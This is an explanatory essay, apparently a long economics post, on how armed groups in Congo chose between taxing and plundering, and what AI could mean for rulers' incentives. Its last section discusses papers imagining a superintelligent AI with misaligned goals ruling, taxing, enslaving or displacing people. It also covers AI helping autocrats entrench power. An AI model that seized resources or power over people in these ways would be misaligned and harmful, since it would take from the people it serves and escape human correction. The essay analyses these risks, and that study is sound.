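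The table shows how armed groups responded when a mineral's price rose. Each number is the percentage-point change in the chance of an outcome when the price rises about 2.7-fold. Coltan's price rise in 2000 was equal to nearly two such increases in a row, so the implied effects are almost twice as large.

| Outcome | Coltan price rises | Gold price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the area | +20 | No clear effect |
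| An armed group controls the mine | +7 | No clear effect |
| An armed group guards the mine | +6 | No clear effect |
| An armed group taxes minerals leaving the mine | +6 | No clear effect |
| An armed group sells permits to work at the mine | No clear effect | +4 |
| An armed group controls the village | No clear effect | +12 |
| An armed group guards the village | No clear effect | +15 |
| An armed group taxes the village food market | −3 | +7 |
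| An armed group runs a tax office in the village | −5 | +7 |
| An armed group runs a court in the village | −5 | No clear effect |

When coltan became valuable, armed groups first fought over the mines. The winners then set up customs posts on the paths out of the mines and guarded the miners who paid. This happened mainly at mines near airstrips, because the roads were poor and coltan left the region by plane.

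When gold became valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. They could not find the gold, so they taxed people and their purchases, which took more administration. Sánchez de la Sierra compared the same armed group over time and found that a rise in the gold price made it 9 percentage points more likely to run a tax office and 7 points more likely to run a court. A rise in the coltan price made it 8 points less likely to run either. Groups that could easily tax coltan on a path seem to have lost interest in governing villagers.

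English kings could collect much of their revenue by taxing foreign trade at the ports. French kings had to tax people and sales across the interior, and they built a larger administration to do it.

The study has weaknesses. It relies on residents' memories of events many years earlier, and its coltan results depend largely on a single boom. Different groups were also active at different times, and the army units that profited from gold were absent during the coltan boom. Leaving those units out of the analysis weakens the link between gold and control of villages but strengthens the link between gold and tax offices. The main conclusion, that a ruler's choice of where to settle and what to build depends on what he can see, therefore seems sound.

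### Which armed groups made people better off

Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by counting the cattle people acquired, the weddings a village held and the people who moved there. Weddings are a useful sign because the groom's side has to pay a bride price. Villages under a militia scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on this measure, and those under army units scored 0.32 higher. Groups from outside the area, which mostly had foreign ties, made no clear difference.

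Like Olson's stationary bandit, these outside groups settled and collected taxes, and they often guarded the mines. But the people they ruled apparently gained nothing from this. The groups also carried out 60% of the 931 attacks on villages that the survey recorded.

Armed groups may have chosen villages that were already doing well. To check this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement, after which many groups left the places they controlled. He compared villages that a militia had held with villages where no group had ruled. The estimated benefit of militia rule was much larger in this comparison, at 0.71 standard deviations. But nearly all of it came from people moving in, while cattle purchases barely changed. A militia may have made a village safer than its neighbours without making it richer.

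Being local only partly explains why militias did better. Residents regarded village militias as legitimate in 75% of cases and larger regional militias in only 20%, yet the benefits came mainly from the regional ones. Village militias were often too weak to protect anyone. People seem to have done best under rulers who had some reason to care about them and were strong enough to keep others out.

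### The NDC-R

The NDC-R, a militia that dates from 2008, shows how much of a state an armed group can build. In September 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It owned 2,028 AK-47 rifles, 1,180 spears and 66 satellite phones.

The finance agency of the NDC-R, a militia in Congo, counted the people in each village, carried out audits and collected a monthly tax from each adult. It tracked the tax with tokens, much as Belgium had when it ruled Congo. The militia also sold mining permits, taxed minerals, took food from farmers every week and charged tolls on the roads. Businesses paid 10% of their turnover, a rate the militia chose to compete with the government's. Only the militia could sell beer, spirits and cigarettes. A separate agency watched for enemies and for traders to tax.

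The NDC-R was a proto-state. It punished theft, sexual offences, spying and tax evasion under its own legal system, ran campaigns to explain its mission to civilians, and had a logo and an anthem.

All this took a lot of people. The NDC-R had one member for every 16 adults it taxed, so each member had to live on what 16 mostly poor people could spare.

### Why rulers preferred grain

A difference like the one between coltan and gold may help explain where the first states appeared. Farmers have to harvest cereals such as wheat and rice within a short period and store them for the rest of the year, so a tax collector who arrives after the harvest can find the store and take some of it. Cassava, a root crop, can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it. It rots soon after they dig it up, and it is heavy to transport because it contains so much water.

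Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that states grew up around cereals because grain is easy to tax. They think taxation created the surplus that fed kings and soldiers, whereas the usual explanation is that farming produced the surplus first. Suppose each family grows only as much grain as it needs, and a ruler starts taking some of it. Fewer people survive, so those who remain have more land each and produce more than they eat. The ruler takes the difference.

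One of their tests used records of 952 pre-industrial societies, ranked from 1 (no authority above the local community) to 5 (large states). Hierarchy might have led to cereal farming, rather than the reverse, if rulers forced people to grow cereals, so the researchers predicted each society's main crop from how many more calories cereals would yield there than root crops. Growing cereals raised a society's rank by about 1.2 levels, roughly the difference between independent villages and a small chiefdom. Better land made no difference once they accounted for the crop.

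Another test used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Maize, potatoes and other crops changed which crops grew best in most places. Hierarchy increased where cereals gained an advantage over root crops, but not where the land merely became more productive. The researchers also found that ancient cities and temples were more common in places that had the wild relatives of cereals but not those of root crops.

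The evidence from pre-industrial societies is weaker than it first appears. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main result in a replication with the same title, but when they limited the influence of the most extreme 3% of crop yields, the effect fell by half and could have been due to chance. Among societies that farmed, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy whichever crop they grew. The replication did not re-examine the evidence from the crop exchange or from ancient cities, so the theory still has reasonable support. Mayshar and colleagues also accept that cereals could have helped states form in other ways, such as by making trade easier.

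Gold is about as hard to seize as cassava, but it still led to tax offices in Congolese villages. This is probably because a family can eat its own cassava unnoticed, whereas a miner has to sell his gold and spend the money. A ruler can therefore tax hidden wealth if its owner spends it where the ruler can see.

### What a ruler could find in an AI economy

An economy that ran on AI would contain some things as visible as coltan and others as easy to hide as gold.

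| Possible source of revenue | Could a ruler find it? | Could its owner hide or move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Easily, because it is large and uses a lot of electricity | Not the building, but the owner could move the work elsewhere |
| AI chips | Easily, when thousands of them run in one place | Yes, since one lorry can carry millions of dollars' worth |
| Power plants and lines | Easily | No |
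| Copies of an AI model | With difficulty | Yes, by sending them abroad or putting them on a small drive |
| Online income | Only with records from banks or platforms | Often, by receiving it in another country |
| Digital money | Partly, since public ledgers show many payments but often not who made them | Yes, within minutes, unless a company holds it and freezes it |
| Housing and shopping | Easily | Only by going somewhere else |

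A ruler who could not find someone's online income could tax their house and shopping instead, as armed groups did in gold-mining villages. But the miners' families lived within a few days' walk of the mine, while the owners of an AI company might live and spend their money on another continent. A poor region could therefore have a large data centre and almost none of the income it produces. The ruler of a private city full of rich investors would have plenty to tax, but would need good records and courts that rich people were willing to use.

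AI could also change how much income a ruler can see. Software that compared millions of payments might find income that a human auditor would miss, which would make online income more like coltan, which is hard to hide. But people with online income could use AI to spread it across thousands of accounts. The ruler would probably have the advantage over them only if banks gave him their records.

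### Taxing machines when wages shrink

Existing governments also have to worry about this, because wages are among the easiest things to tax. Employers report them and usually deduct the tax themselves. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from wages falls towards zero as capital takes a larger share of income. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, gives their formula for this maximum as a share of the economy:

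(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable wages respond to the tax rate. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, a government can raise at most 46% of output by taxing wages. If capital receives 90%, the limit is under 10%.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting taxes from wages to what people buy. A government could include AI services by taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, when companies sell them to consumers but not when businesses use them. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing computing equipment at this stage, because that would discourage people from building it. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) is more favourable to taxing AI itself, and finds that this becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.

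If AI systems eventually owned much of the economy and used its output for their own purposes, a tax on what people buy would miss most of that output. Korinek and Lockwood think a government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is about 4% a year, roughly how much less people value something for each year they have to wait for it.

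This is good advice for a government that has a working tax office and wants its economy to grow. An armed group lacks the records and staff to tax every purchase. It would probably tax computing equipment first, despite the damage to investment, because the equipment is all in one building.

It is less clear how much revenue an established state would lose. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax wages more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the governments' deficit grows by nearly 1% of output. Tax receipts rise more slowly than the economy, and people want more healthcare and education as they become richer. If governments provided only the same services as before, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of output.

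That would strain a state's budget but not bring the state down. But the scenario assumes fairly modest automation, with machines taking over 5% of tasks in private business and half as many in public services. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that if AI could do every essential task, the share of income going to owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots, would rise gradually towards 100%. A state that could tax those owners might be richer than any state today.

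Many states could not tax the owners of AI, because the owners would live elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues find that foreign ownership can increase the deficit even when governments hold services fixed, since income paid abroad escapes the tax on local spending. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also treats the foreign-owned share of AI as the crucial number. The United States could probably still pay its soldiers. A country that rented all its AI from American companies would have more trouble, and an armed group might more easily compete with its government.

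### A data centre or a town

Suppose a ruler has 200 guards and clerks who cost $5,000 each a year, or $1 million in total. They can control a town or a data centre, but not both.

The town's residents earn $40 million a year. The ruler taxes income at 10%, but they hide half of it, so he collects $2 million. After paying his staff, he has $1 million left.

The data centre earns $100 million a year from customers abroad and spends $85 million on electricity, engineers and new chips. Its owner would rather give up some of the remaining $15 million than close. The ruler demands $10 million and has $9 million left after paying his staff. The data centre might shut down before paying him, but he would still do better there than in the town if the chance of payment were above 20%. He would then provide no guards or courts for the town. In Congo, armed groups likewise ran fewer courts in villages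 linked to coltan mines when the coltan price rose.

AI could make the town more attractive. If software cut the share of income that residents hide from 50% to 25%, he would collect $3 million there. He would then choose the data centre only if the chance of payment was above 30%.

The data centre's profit is also a less reliable source of revenue than the residents' income. If the data centre lost 15% of its customers and its costs stayed the same, it would have no profit for the ruler to take. He would still collect $1.7 million from the town's residents if they lost 15% of their income.

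### How a data centre differs from a mine

If a new ruler took control of a data centre, its customers would have good reasons to leave. A hospital that rents computers there would care a great deal about who controls the building, because that person might be able to read or change the hospital's records, whereas someone who buys coltan may not know or care who guarded the mine. The hospital could also probably move its work to another data centre much faster than a coltan buyer could open a new mine.

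A ruler would also depend on people he did not control. Miners can dig coltan with simple tools, but a data centre needs skilled engineers and chips that only a few companies make. The engineers could leave, and foreign governments could block the sale of new chips. The old chips would be worth much less within several years. Even a ruler who seized the local power plant would need spare parts for it.

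The company that owned a data centre might be able to shut it down from another country. It could cancel passwords, stop the software or delete the keys needed to read the models stored there. The ruler would then have expensive equipment that earned nothing. An enemy could also destroy the data centre, whereas a coltan mine would still contain coltan after an attack. Drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

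A careful ruler might therefore leave the company in charge, as HTS left civilian managers at Bab al-Hawa. He could guard the site, stay away from the computers and collect money through the price of electricity. Power lines might be a better source of revenue than the data centre. They are fixed in place, and a ruler who controlled them could also charge the town and cut off anyone who refused to pay. Income from the town would give him some reason to want it to prosper.

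This works only if the company believes he will keep his demands low. If it expects him to take everything next year, it will start moving its work elsewhere now. If he expects the company to leave, he will gain more by threatening the building, demanding one large ransom and selling the chips.

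## How long would rulers expect to stay in power?

Olson pointed out that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has little reason to limit what he takes, because someone else will collect next year's taxes. A ruler's time horizon, or how far ahead he counts his gains, depends on his patience and his chance of losing control.

### When taxing pays better than plundering

Suppose a ruler can collect *T* from a territory every year. If he plunders it instead, he gets *S* this year but only *s* in each later year, because people have lost their animals and tools and have little reason to replace them.

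To compare the two, we need his discount factor, *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives what a gain one year from now is worth to him today. If *d* is 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 now, and $100 the year after is worth $81. Over all future years, the two choices are worth:

Taxing: *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *d*)

Plundering: *S* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + … = *S* + *ds* / (1 − *d*)

Taxing is at least as good as plundering when:

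*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, he needs a discount factor of at least 70/90, or 0.78.

A ruler's discount factor depends on both his patience and his security. Suppose he values a guaranteed gain next year at 95% of the same gain today. If he also has a 10% chance of losing control each year, his discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. In this example, he taxes only if his yearly chance of losing control is below about 18%.

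| Yearly chance of losing control | Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of plundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 600 | 290 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 207 | 159 |
| 18% | 0.78 | 136 | 135 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 90 | 120 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 57 | 109 |

The table assumes that the risk is the same every year and that a ruler who loses control gets nothing more from the territory.

### The FDLR in eastern Congo

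The best test of this idea comes from a militia that suddenly lost the villages it taxed. Former Rwandan soldiers and militiamen, including some who had carried out the 1994 genocide, formed the FDLR in eastern Congo. By 2008 it governed most of Basile, a remote area of about 3,100 square kilometres. It ran courts in 94% of the villages it controlled there and tax offices in 83%. In a typical year, armed groups attacked about 6% of these villages, half the rate elsewhere.

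In March 2009 about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 UN troops began Kimia II, an operation to drive out the FDLR. The FDLR left most of the villages with little fighting and moved to camps in a nearby forest. The army could stop it from collecting regular taxes, but soldiers often lived in distant barracks, so the FDLR could still raid at night. Congo's government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so violence in Basile probably did not cause the operation.

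*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) compares 18 villages that the FDLR had governed with 175 others in the same two provinces between 2005 and 2012. It leaves out a neighbouring district to which some of the fighters had fled. Before the operation, the FDLR pillaged about 6% of its own villages in a year. Afterwards, that share rose by 21 percentage points relative to the comparison villages.

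The FDLR's income from its poll tax fell by about $430 per village a year, from $474. Its income from pillage rose by about $370, from $185, although this estimate is imprecise. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, later estimated the FDLR's tax revenue before the operation at about $17,900 per village a year, including tolls and market fees. The estimates differ so much that we should treat all the dollar amounts as rough. But both suggest that before the operation the FDLR earned far more from taxing its villages than from robbing them.

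The later figures suggest that a commander could earn more by taxing than by raiding even if he expected to stay only a few months. An average raid took goods worth about $5,500, while taxing a village brought in about $1,500 a month, so taxing would earn more for a commander who expected to stay at least 3.7 months. Raids paid badly partly because they usually lasted less than an hour, and the fighters often had to kidnap villagers to carry what they stole.

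### Other explanations for the raids

The FDLR might have had other reasons to attack these villages, and the researchers tested several of them.

| Other explanation | What Henn and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The FDLR was trying to retake the villages | Attempts at conquest did not increase |
| It was punishing people for helping the army | Punishment attacks rose by about 4 points, less than a fifth of the rise in all attacks |
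| Its leaders had ordered attacks everywhere | Pillage did not clearly increase in villages it held outside Basile |
| The whole area had become more violent | Other armed groups did not attack these villages more often |
| Villagers had become more likely to report attacks | A separate conflict database and interviews with former fighters also showed an increase |
| The FDLR had lost income and needed money | Attacks rose only in villages that it could no longer tax regularly |

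Lost income is the hardest of these to rule out. A militia without taxes has to get food some other way, but it would still have good reason to spare any village it could tax. Need and a short time horizon probably both contributed.

The fighters' accounts support the main explanation. The researchers interviewed 22 of them, who described 51 attacks and said 42 were for plunder. Another former fighter in the region said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". The raids continued for four or five years, until the army took firm control of Basile and the fighters moved to other provinces.

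### Autocrats' time in power and property rights

Eighteen villages are a small sample, and a national ruler might behave differently from a militia commander. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, tested the theory on autocrats. They could not observe how long each autocrat expected to last, so they used the number of years he had already ruled.

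This is a reasonable substitute, because autocrats tend to become safer with time. Between 1948 and 1982, an autocrat had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in his first year and a 20% chance in his second. In most years after the sixth, the chance was below 10%. An officer usually obeys if he expects the other officers to obey, so a ruler who has survived for several years is safer partly because people expect him to stay in power.

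A new autocrat would not necessarily plunder, even though a 32% risk is well above the 18% limit in the example. About half of coup attempts fail, and he can also expect his position to improve. Suppose his chance of losing power is 32% this year, 20% next year and 10% every year after that. Taxing is then worth 151 to him and plundering 140. He would plunder if he expected the risk to stay at 32%.

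Clague and colleagues used six measures of how well governments respected property and contracts. They included inflation, investors' ratings of the risk that a government would seize their assets, and the share of a country's money kept in banks. People who do not trust their banks or courts tend to hold cash instead. Within the same country, five of the six measures improved the longer an autocrat stayed in power.

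Good policies might also have kept autocrats in power, which would produce the same pattern. If that were the main explanation, property rights should have tracked an autocrat's tenure a year later more closely than his tenure a year earlier, but they didn't. The link should also have been stronger for elected leaders, who probably depend more on good policies to keep their jobs, but it was weaker. Another test, using the autocrat's age on taking power and his predecessor's tenure, gave mixed results. The evidence supports Olson's theory but doesn't prove it.

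Democracies protect property through courts, which can stop an elected leader from seizing it even though he may expect to leave office within a few years. New democracies often lack strong courts. At the same level of income, a two-year-old democracy scored worse than an autocrat in his second year on four of the six measures. After 25 years, democracies were ahead on four of the six.

### Why it matters who rules next

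Even a secure autocrat will die. If he names no heir, his allies have less reason to stay loyal as he gets older, because they do not know whether the next ruler will reward them. If he names one, the heir has a reason to get rid of him.

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eased both problems. Everyone knows who will rule next, and a son is usually young enough to wait. A king's brother may be nearly as old as the king, so he has less time to wait.

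*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs in states that used primogeniture were less likely to lose their thrones to a rival. By 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes further research on 27 monarchies, where primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars and longer dynasties.

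Stable kingdoms may have found it easier to adopt primogeniture. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* partly addresses this problem by looking at what happened after monarchs died naturally, because political unrest does not usually determine when a king dies of illness. These deaths still made civil war more likely, but less so where the eldest son inherited.

A clear successor can help subjects as well as rulers. Even an old king has a reason not to ruin the kingdom if he expects his son to inherit it. A ruling party can have a similar effect. Mexico's presidents left office after six years, but their party, the PRI, governed for about seventy. Clague and colleagues also counted how long a family or party had ruled, rather than one person. Longer rule again went with better property rights, but the result was clear on only three of the six measures.

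### Rulers who stayed and ruined their countries

Some autocrats have ruled for decades and still impoverished their people. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. In 1973 he took over foreign-owned businesses and gave many to his allies. By the time he fell, income per person had dropped by more than half. Robert Mugabe led Zimbabwe from 1980 to 2017. In 2000 his government began seizing commercial farms on a large scale. Farm output collapsed, and hyperinflation followed.

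Mugabe's case fits Olson's theory better than it first appears. The seizures began soon after he lost a referendum and faced his first serious opposition party in years, so even after twenty years in power he had reason to doubt that he would last. Mobutu's case is harder to explain this way, because he had few serious rivals in 1973.

*The Dictator Effect*, by Papaioannou and van Zanden, proposes that dictators govern worse the longer they stay in power, perhaps because they plan less far ahead as they near the end of their rule. This and Clague and colleagues' findings could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Clague and colleagues gave much more weight to an autocrat's first few years than to later ones, so their results mostly describe rulers who are becoming secure. The results are weaker evidence about what happens after thirty years.

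A secure ruler may also keep people poor on purpose, because rich merchants can pay for a rebellion and a good road can bring rebels to the capital. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) found that democracies generally did better than autocracies on a measure of how far governments served their people's long-term interests. Millemaci and his colleagues think the rapid growth of some autocracies probably came from the regimes' self-interest rather than unusual benevolence. This supports Olson's view of why some autocrats let their countries prosper, but also suggests that people should not rely on having such an autocrat.

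### How AI could lengthen a ruler's horizon

Machines that obey a ruler could protect him from his own officers. Officers may abandon him as soon as they think the others will, so he can look secure one day and fall the next. Drones trained to obey him would not change sides because of a rumour. If AI cut the yearly chance of losing power from 25% to 5% for the ruler in the example, he would tax instead of plundering.

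AI could also help a regime outlive its founder. A ruler could leave AI systems with instructions to keep paying his allies and enforcing his laws after his death. His allies would have less reason to fight over the succession. A system that reliably followed those instructions would also not try to take power before the ruler died, as a crown prince might.

Better tax collection would have a similar effect to greater security. If AI raised the yearly tax in the example from 30 to 50, the ruler would keep taxing as long as his yearly chance of losing control stayed below about 42%.

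Expecting to stay in power longer would give a ruler who wanted tax revenue more reason to govern well, but a longer rule would also give a fanatical or incompetent one more time to do damage. People might be unable to remove such a ruler. Zimbabwe's army forced Mugabe out in 2017, which an army of obedient machines would not have done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could help to concentrate power in ways that are hard to reverse.

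### How AI could shorten a ruler's horizon

A ruler's lead in AI might last only a few months. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Suppose a ruler normally has a 3% chance each year of losing to a better-armed enemy. If one year brought ten years of military progress and ten years' worth of risk, his chance of losing that year would be 26%, high enough that he would plunder.

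Rivals could make this worse by threatening to strike first. Two rulers with similar AI might each fear that the other would attack as soon as it got ahead. Each would have a reason to seize chips and money immediately, to build weapons and to keep those resources from the other. Clague and colleagues similarly argue that insecure autocrats take more from their subjects partly because they need to pay soldiers and allies now.

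A ruler who rented his AI would also have to worry about losing access to it. If a foreign company could switch off his drones next month, he might not plan much further ahead than that.

AI could also give rulers more to plunder. If plunder brought in 150 instead of 100, the ruler in the example would tax only while his yearly chance of losing control was below about 10%. Taxing a village was worthwhile for the FDLR even if it expected to stay only four months, because poor villagers had little that fighters could carry away. A ruler who could collect $10 million a year from a data centre, or sell its chips for $50 million, would need to expect to stay about five years for taxing to be worthwhile, even if he valued future money as much as money now.

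AI might therefore make rulers safer from their own officers but less safe from outsiders. Their subjects would probably fare worst while several rulers were competing and the lead kept changing. If one ruler won, or AI progress slowed, whoever remained could expect to rule for much longer.

### Attacking a proto-state without replacing it

Attacking an armed group that governs villages can leave the villagers worse off if nobody takes over protecting them. After Kimia II, an average household in the FDLR's former villages lost about $24 a year less to armed groups and officials, even counting what raiders stole. But the yearly chance that a village had a kidnapping rose by 23 percentage points, from 6%, and the chance that it had sexual violence rose by 12 points, from 4%.

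This may be a common problem. Henn and colleagues studied 3,432 occasions since 1997 when African governments retook territory by force. Rebel violence against civilians tended to rise somewhat afterwards. It did not rise after peace agreements, although governments may negotiate mainly in places where violence is already falling.

Congo had tried negotiation before Kimia II. Under the Sun City peace agreement, which ended the Second Congo War, several rebel groups gave up their territory in return for places in the army and government. These groups held about 90% of the affected villages before the deal and less than 10% three years later. The share of these villages that suffered violence in a year fell from 30% to under 10%, and the rebels did not start plundering.

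The agreement caused trouble later. Some former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army, and one of them, Laurent Nkunda, built up a force of around 10,000. Mutinies became more common, and many new armed groups appeared. Some demanded senior army posts, and one wanted government jobs for people from its home area. They seem to have learned that threatening the state could win them concessions. The agreement involved different groups than Kimia II did and came at the end of a major war, so we cannot be sure that negotiating with the FDLR would have worked as well.

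There are also good reasons to attack. The FDLR was already raiding villages outside its control before 2009, so leaving it alone would have protected the people it taxed but not their neighbours. The raids in Basile eventually stopped, while households kept paying less. A settled group can also use its territory to prepare for a larger war, as HTS did in Idlib. If governments promised never to attack such groups, more people might form them.

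Henn and colleagues conclude that using force against rebels makes more sense when the state can prevent crime afterwards, and that negotiating makes more sense when the state can keep its promises and convincingly refuse to bargain with the next group. If the state is weak and nobody challenges the rebels' control, leaving them alone may be best for the people they rule. Politicians may find that hard to accept, especially if the rebels are foreign or have committed atrocities.

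AI could make the mistake of Kimia II easier to repeat. A government might wipe a militia's tax records and block its payments in a day, without sending anyone to the villages. If the militia still had its drones, it could rob the people it could no longer tax. The government would need police or soldiers ready to protect the villages, possibly for several years. It could also offer paid civilian work to fighters who gave up their weapons. Such programmes have had limited success in Congo, but they could help most just after an attack, when the risk of plunder is highest.

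## AI systems as rulers, and whether any ruler would still need people

The FDLR protected villagers while it could tax them and robbed them once it could not. A ruler whose income came from machines might never need the people it ruled. This is most worrying if the ruler is an AI system, which would have no friends or relatives among them. But a president or chief executive with enough obedient machines could need people almost as little.

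Many people who study AI risk expect that a very powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill people or leave them with nothing. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that it might tax them or trade with them instead, partly for the reasons Olson gave about bandits.

### Thompson's four settings

Thompson imagines an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, regardless of human welfare. This requires zinc, which people own, so the AI has to buy it or steal it.

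Suppose people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI gains 10 by stealing and 6 by buying, but loses 5 if people punish it for stealing, so it will buy if it expects punishment. People will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than they would from the theft. If they would lose 8 from a theft and 3 from punishing it, the threat is believable. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, they will put up with the theft, much as societies put up with some crime. This assumes that people notice when the AI steals.

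Next, Thompson assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but that people can move to an area another AI controls. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and take some of their productive capacity with them. A patient AI will therefore take only a share, under the same condition that makes a human ruler tax rather than plunder. This works only if the AIs compete. Two of them could agree to send back anyone who left, and an AI with no use for more people might not let them in.

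Thompson then considers a single AI ruling people who cannot leave. The AI still gains by taxing them, as Olson's stationary bandit does. Thompson expects it to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected a stronger one to replace it soon would have a short time horizon, like any insecure ruler.

This creates a problem for AI safety researchers who want to train AI systems to care only about the near future. They expect such systems to be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off, but Thompson points out that if one gained power anyway, it would have little reason to leave anything for next year.

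A patient AI might limit its own power. Suppose people produce 100 when they are unsure how much the AI will take, and it takes 40. If it could convince them it would never take more than 35%, and they then produced 140, it would collect 49. Nobody could enforce that promise, so people would have to rely on the AI wanting to be believed the next year.

The AI could also enslave people. Thompson argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for enslaved people if this raised their output. But an owner can lose interest in keeping people healthy when replacements are cheap. Many sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean worked enslaved people to death because buying more people from Africa was often cheaper than keeping the ones they had alive.

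Suppose the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson takes an answer from Leeson's research on precolonial west central Africa, where producers of goods such as ivory and rubber dealt with stronger traders who could rob them. The producers kept little in stock and had the traders pay for goods before delivery.

People could do the same with zinc. If they produced only enough to live on, the AI would find little to steal. Suppose it would gain 10 by buying zinc and 7 by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. It would pay in advance if a gain at the time of delivery were worth at least 70% as much to it as the same gain today. A less patient AI would ignore people, and they would stay poor.

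| Setting | What people can do | What the AI does if this works | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | Punish theft | Buys what it needs | Punishment costs people more than the theft |
| Other AIs control nearby areas | Leave | Takes a limited share | The AI is impatient |
| One AI rules a trapped population | Produce less after a theft | Taxes them | The AI is impatient |
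| The AI has no future stake | Produce only enough to live on | Pays in advance | The AI is impatient and ignores them |

Thompson describes each setting as worse for people than the one before. But in the paper's formulas, people do as well when the AI pays in advance as when they can punish it, and better than when it taxes them. This result seems too optimistic, because it assumes the AI can only buy from people, steal from them or ignore them. The AI might also force them to work, just as a slave raider who finds no crop to steal can force people to plant one. People would also have to live without anything worth stealing, which would rule out most power stations and hospitals.

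Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

- People cannot credibly punish the AI.
- They cannot leave.
- The AI cares little about the future.

This argument usefully challenges the idea that great power and bad goals are enough to cause a catastrophe, but it also depends on human output being worth keeping.

### When people cost more than they produce

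Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI's factory can make either 20 tonnes of zinc a year or machine parts worth 50. For each tonne of zinc it makes, it gives up machine parts worth 2.5. A person who can make only 2 tonnes a year still frees the AI to make machine parts worth 5 more, so the AI gains by leaving some zinc production to people.

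But the person also needs land for food and energy for heat. Suppose the AI could use the same land and energy to run computers that produced 8 a year. By supporting the person, the AI would give up 8 a year to get 5, so it would gain 3 a year by not supporting them.

Comparative advantage explains how an AI could best use a person who is there anyway, but not whether keeping that person alive is worthwhile. That depends on whether the person's work is worth more than the land and energy needed to support them would be in another use. If the work were worth 5 and the land and energy 3, the AI would gain 2 by supporting the person and could take that as tax. If better tools doubled the value of the work to 10, the AI would gain 2 even if the land and energy were worth 8.

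A ruler's patience no longer protects people once they cost more than they produce. Suppose driving someone off their land would cost an AI ruler 20 and gain it 3 a year. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would value all the future gains at 6 and leave the person alone. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9, would value them at 30 and drive the person out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for many years, makes a similar objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He points out that comparative advantage assumes that workers continue to exist. It did not save horses once cars replaced them, because their work was not always worth the hay they ate. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Comparative advantage also did not protect Native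 Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

Unlike horses, people can own land and shares. Someone who owned the land in the example could rent it to the AI for 8 and live on the rent. But this works only if somebody can make the AI pay, as in Thompson's setting, where people can punish it.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, as in the factory example that illustrated Coase's ideas. This would work only if they had something the AI wanted, and they may not. They may also be unable to offer enough, as in the land example, where a person who produces 5 cannot outbid a use worth 8.

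### Would human work lose its value?

In Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the main danger comes from things that nobody can make more of, such as land. The argument uses a standard formula for output:

Output = *A* × labour^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*

Here *A* measures technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose *c* is 0.1, so landowners receive a tenth of all income. If AI increased the number of workers and the amount of capital a hundredfold but the amount of land stayed the same, output would grow only about 63-fold (100^0.9). Output per worker would fall by 37%, and so would wages, while the rent on each acre, including the land that grows people's food, would rise 63-fold.

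Better technology could keep wages where they were, but in the example it would have to raise productivity by about 58%. Barnett thinks AI could do that for many years, but that technology will eventually approach physical limits. He puts the chance that wages fall below what people need to live on at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He acknowledges that these are guesses. They cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

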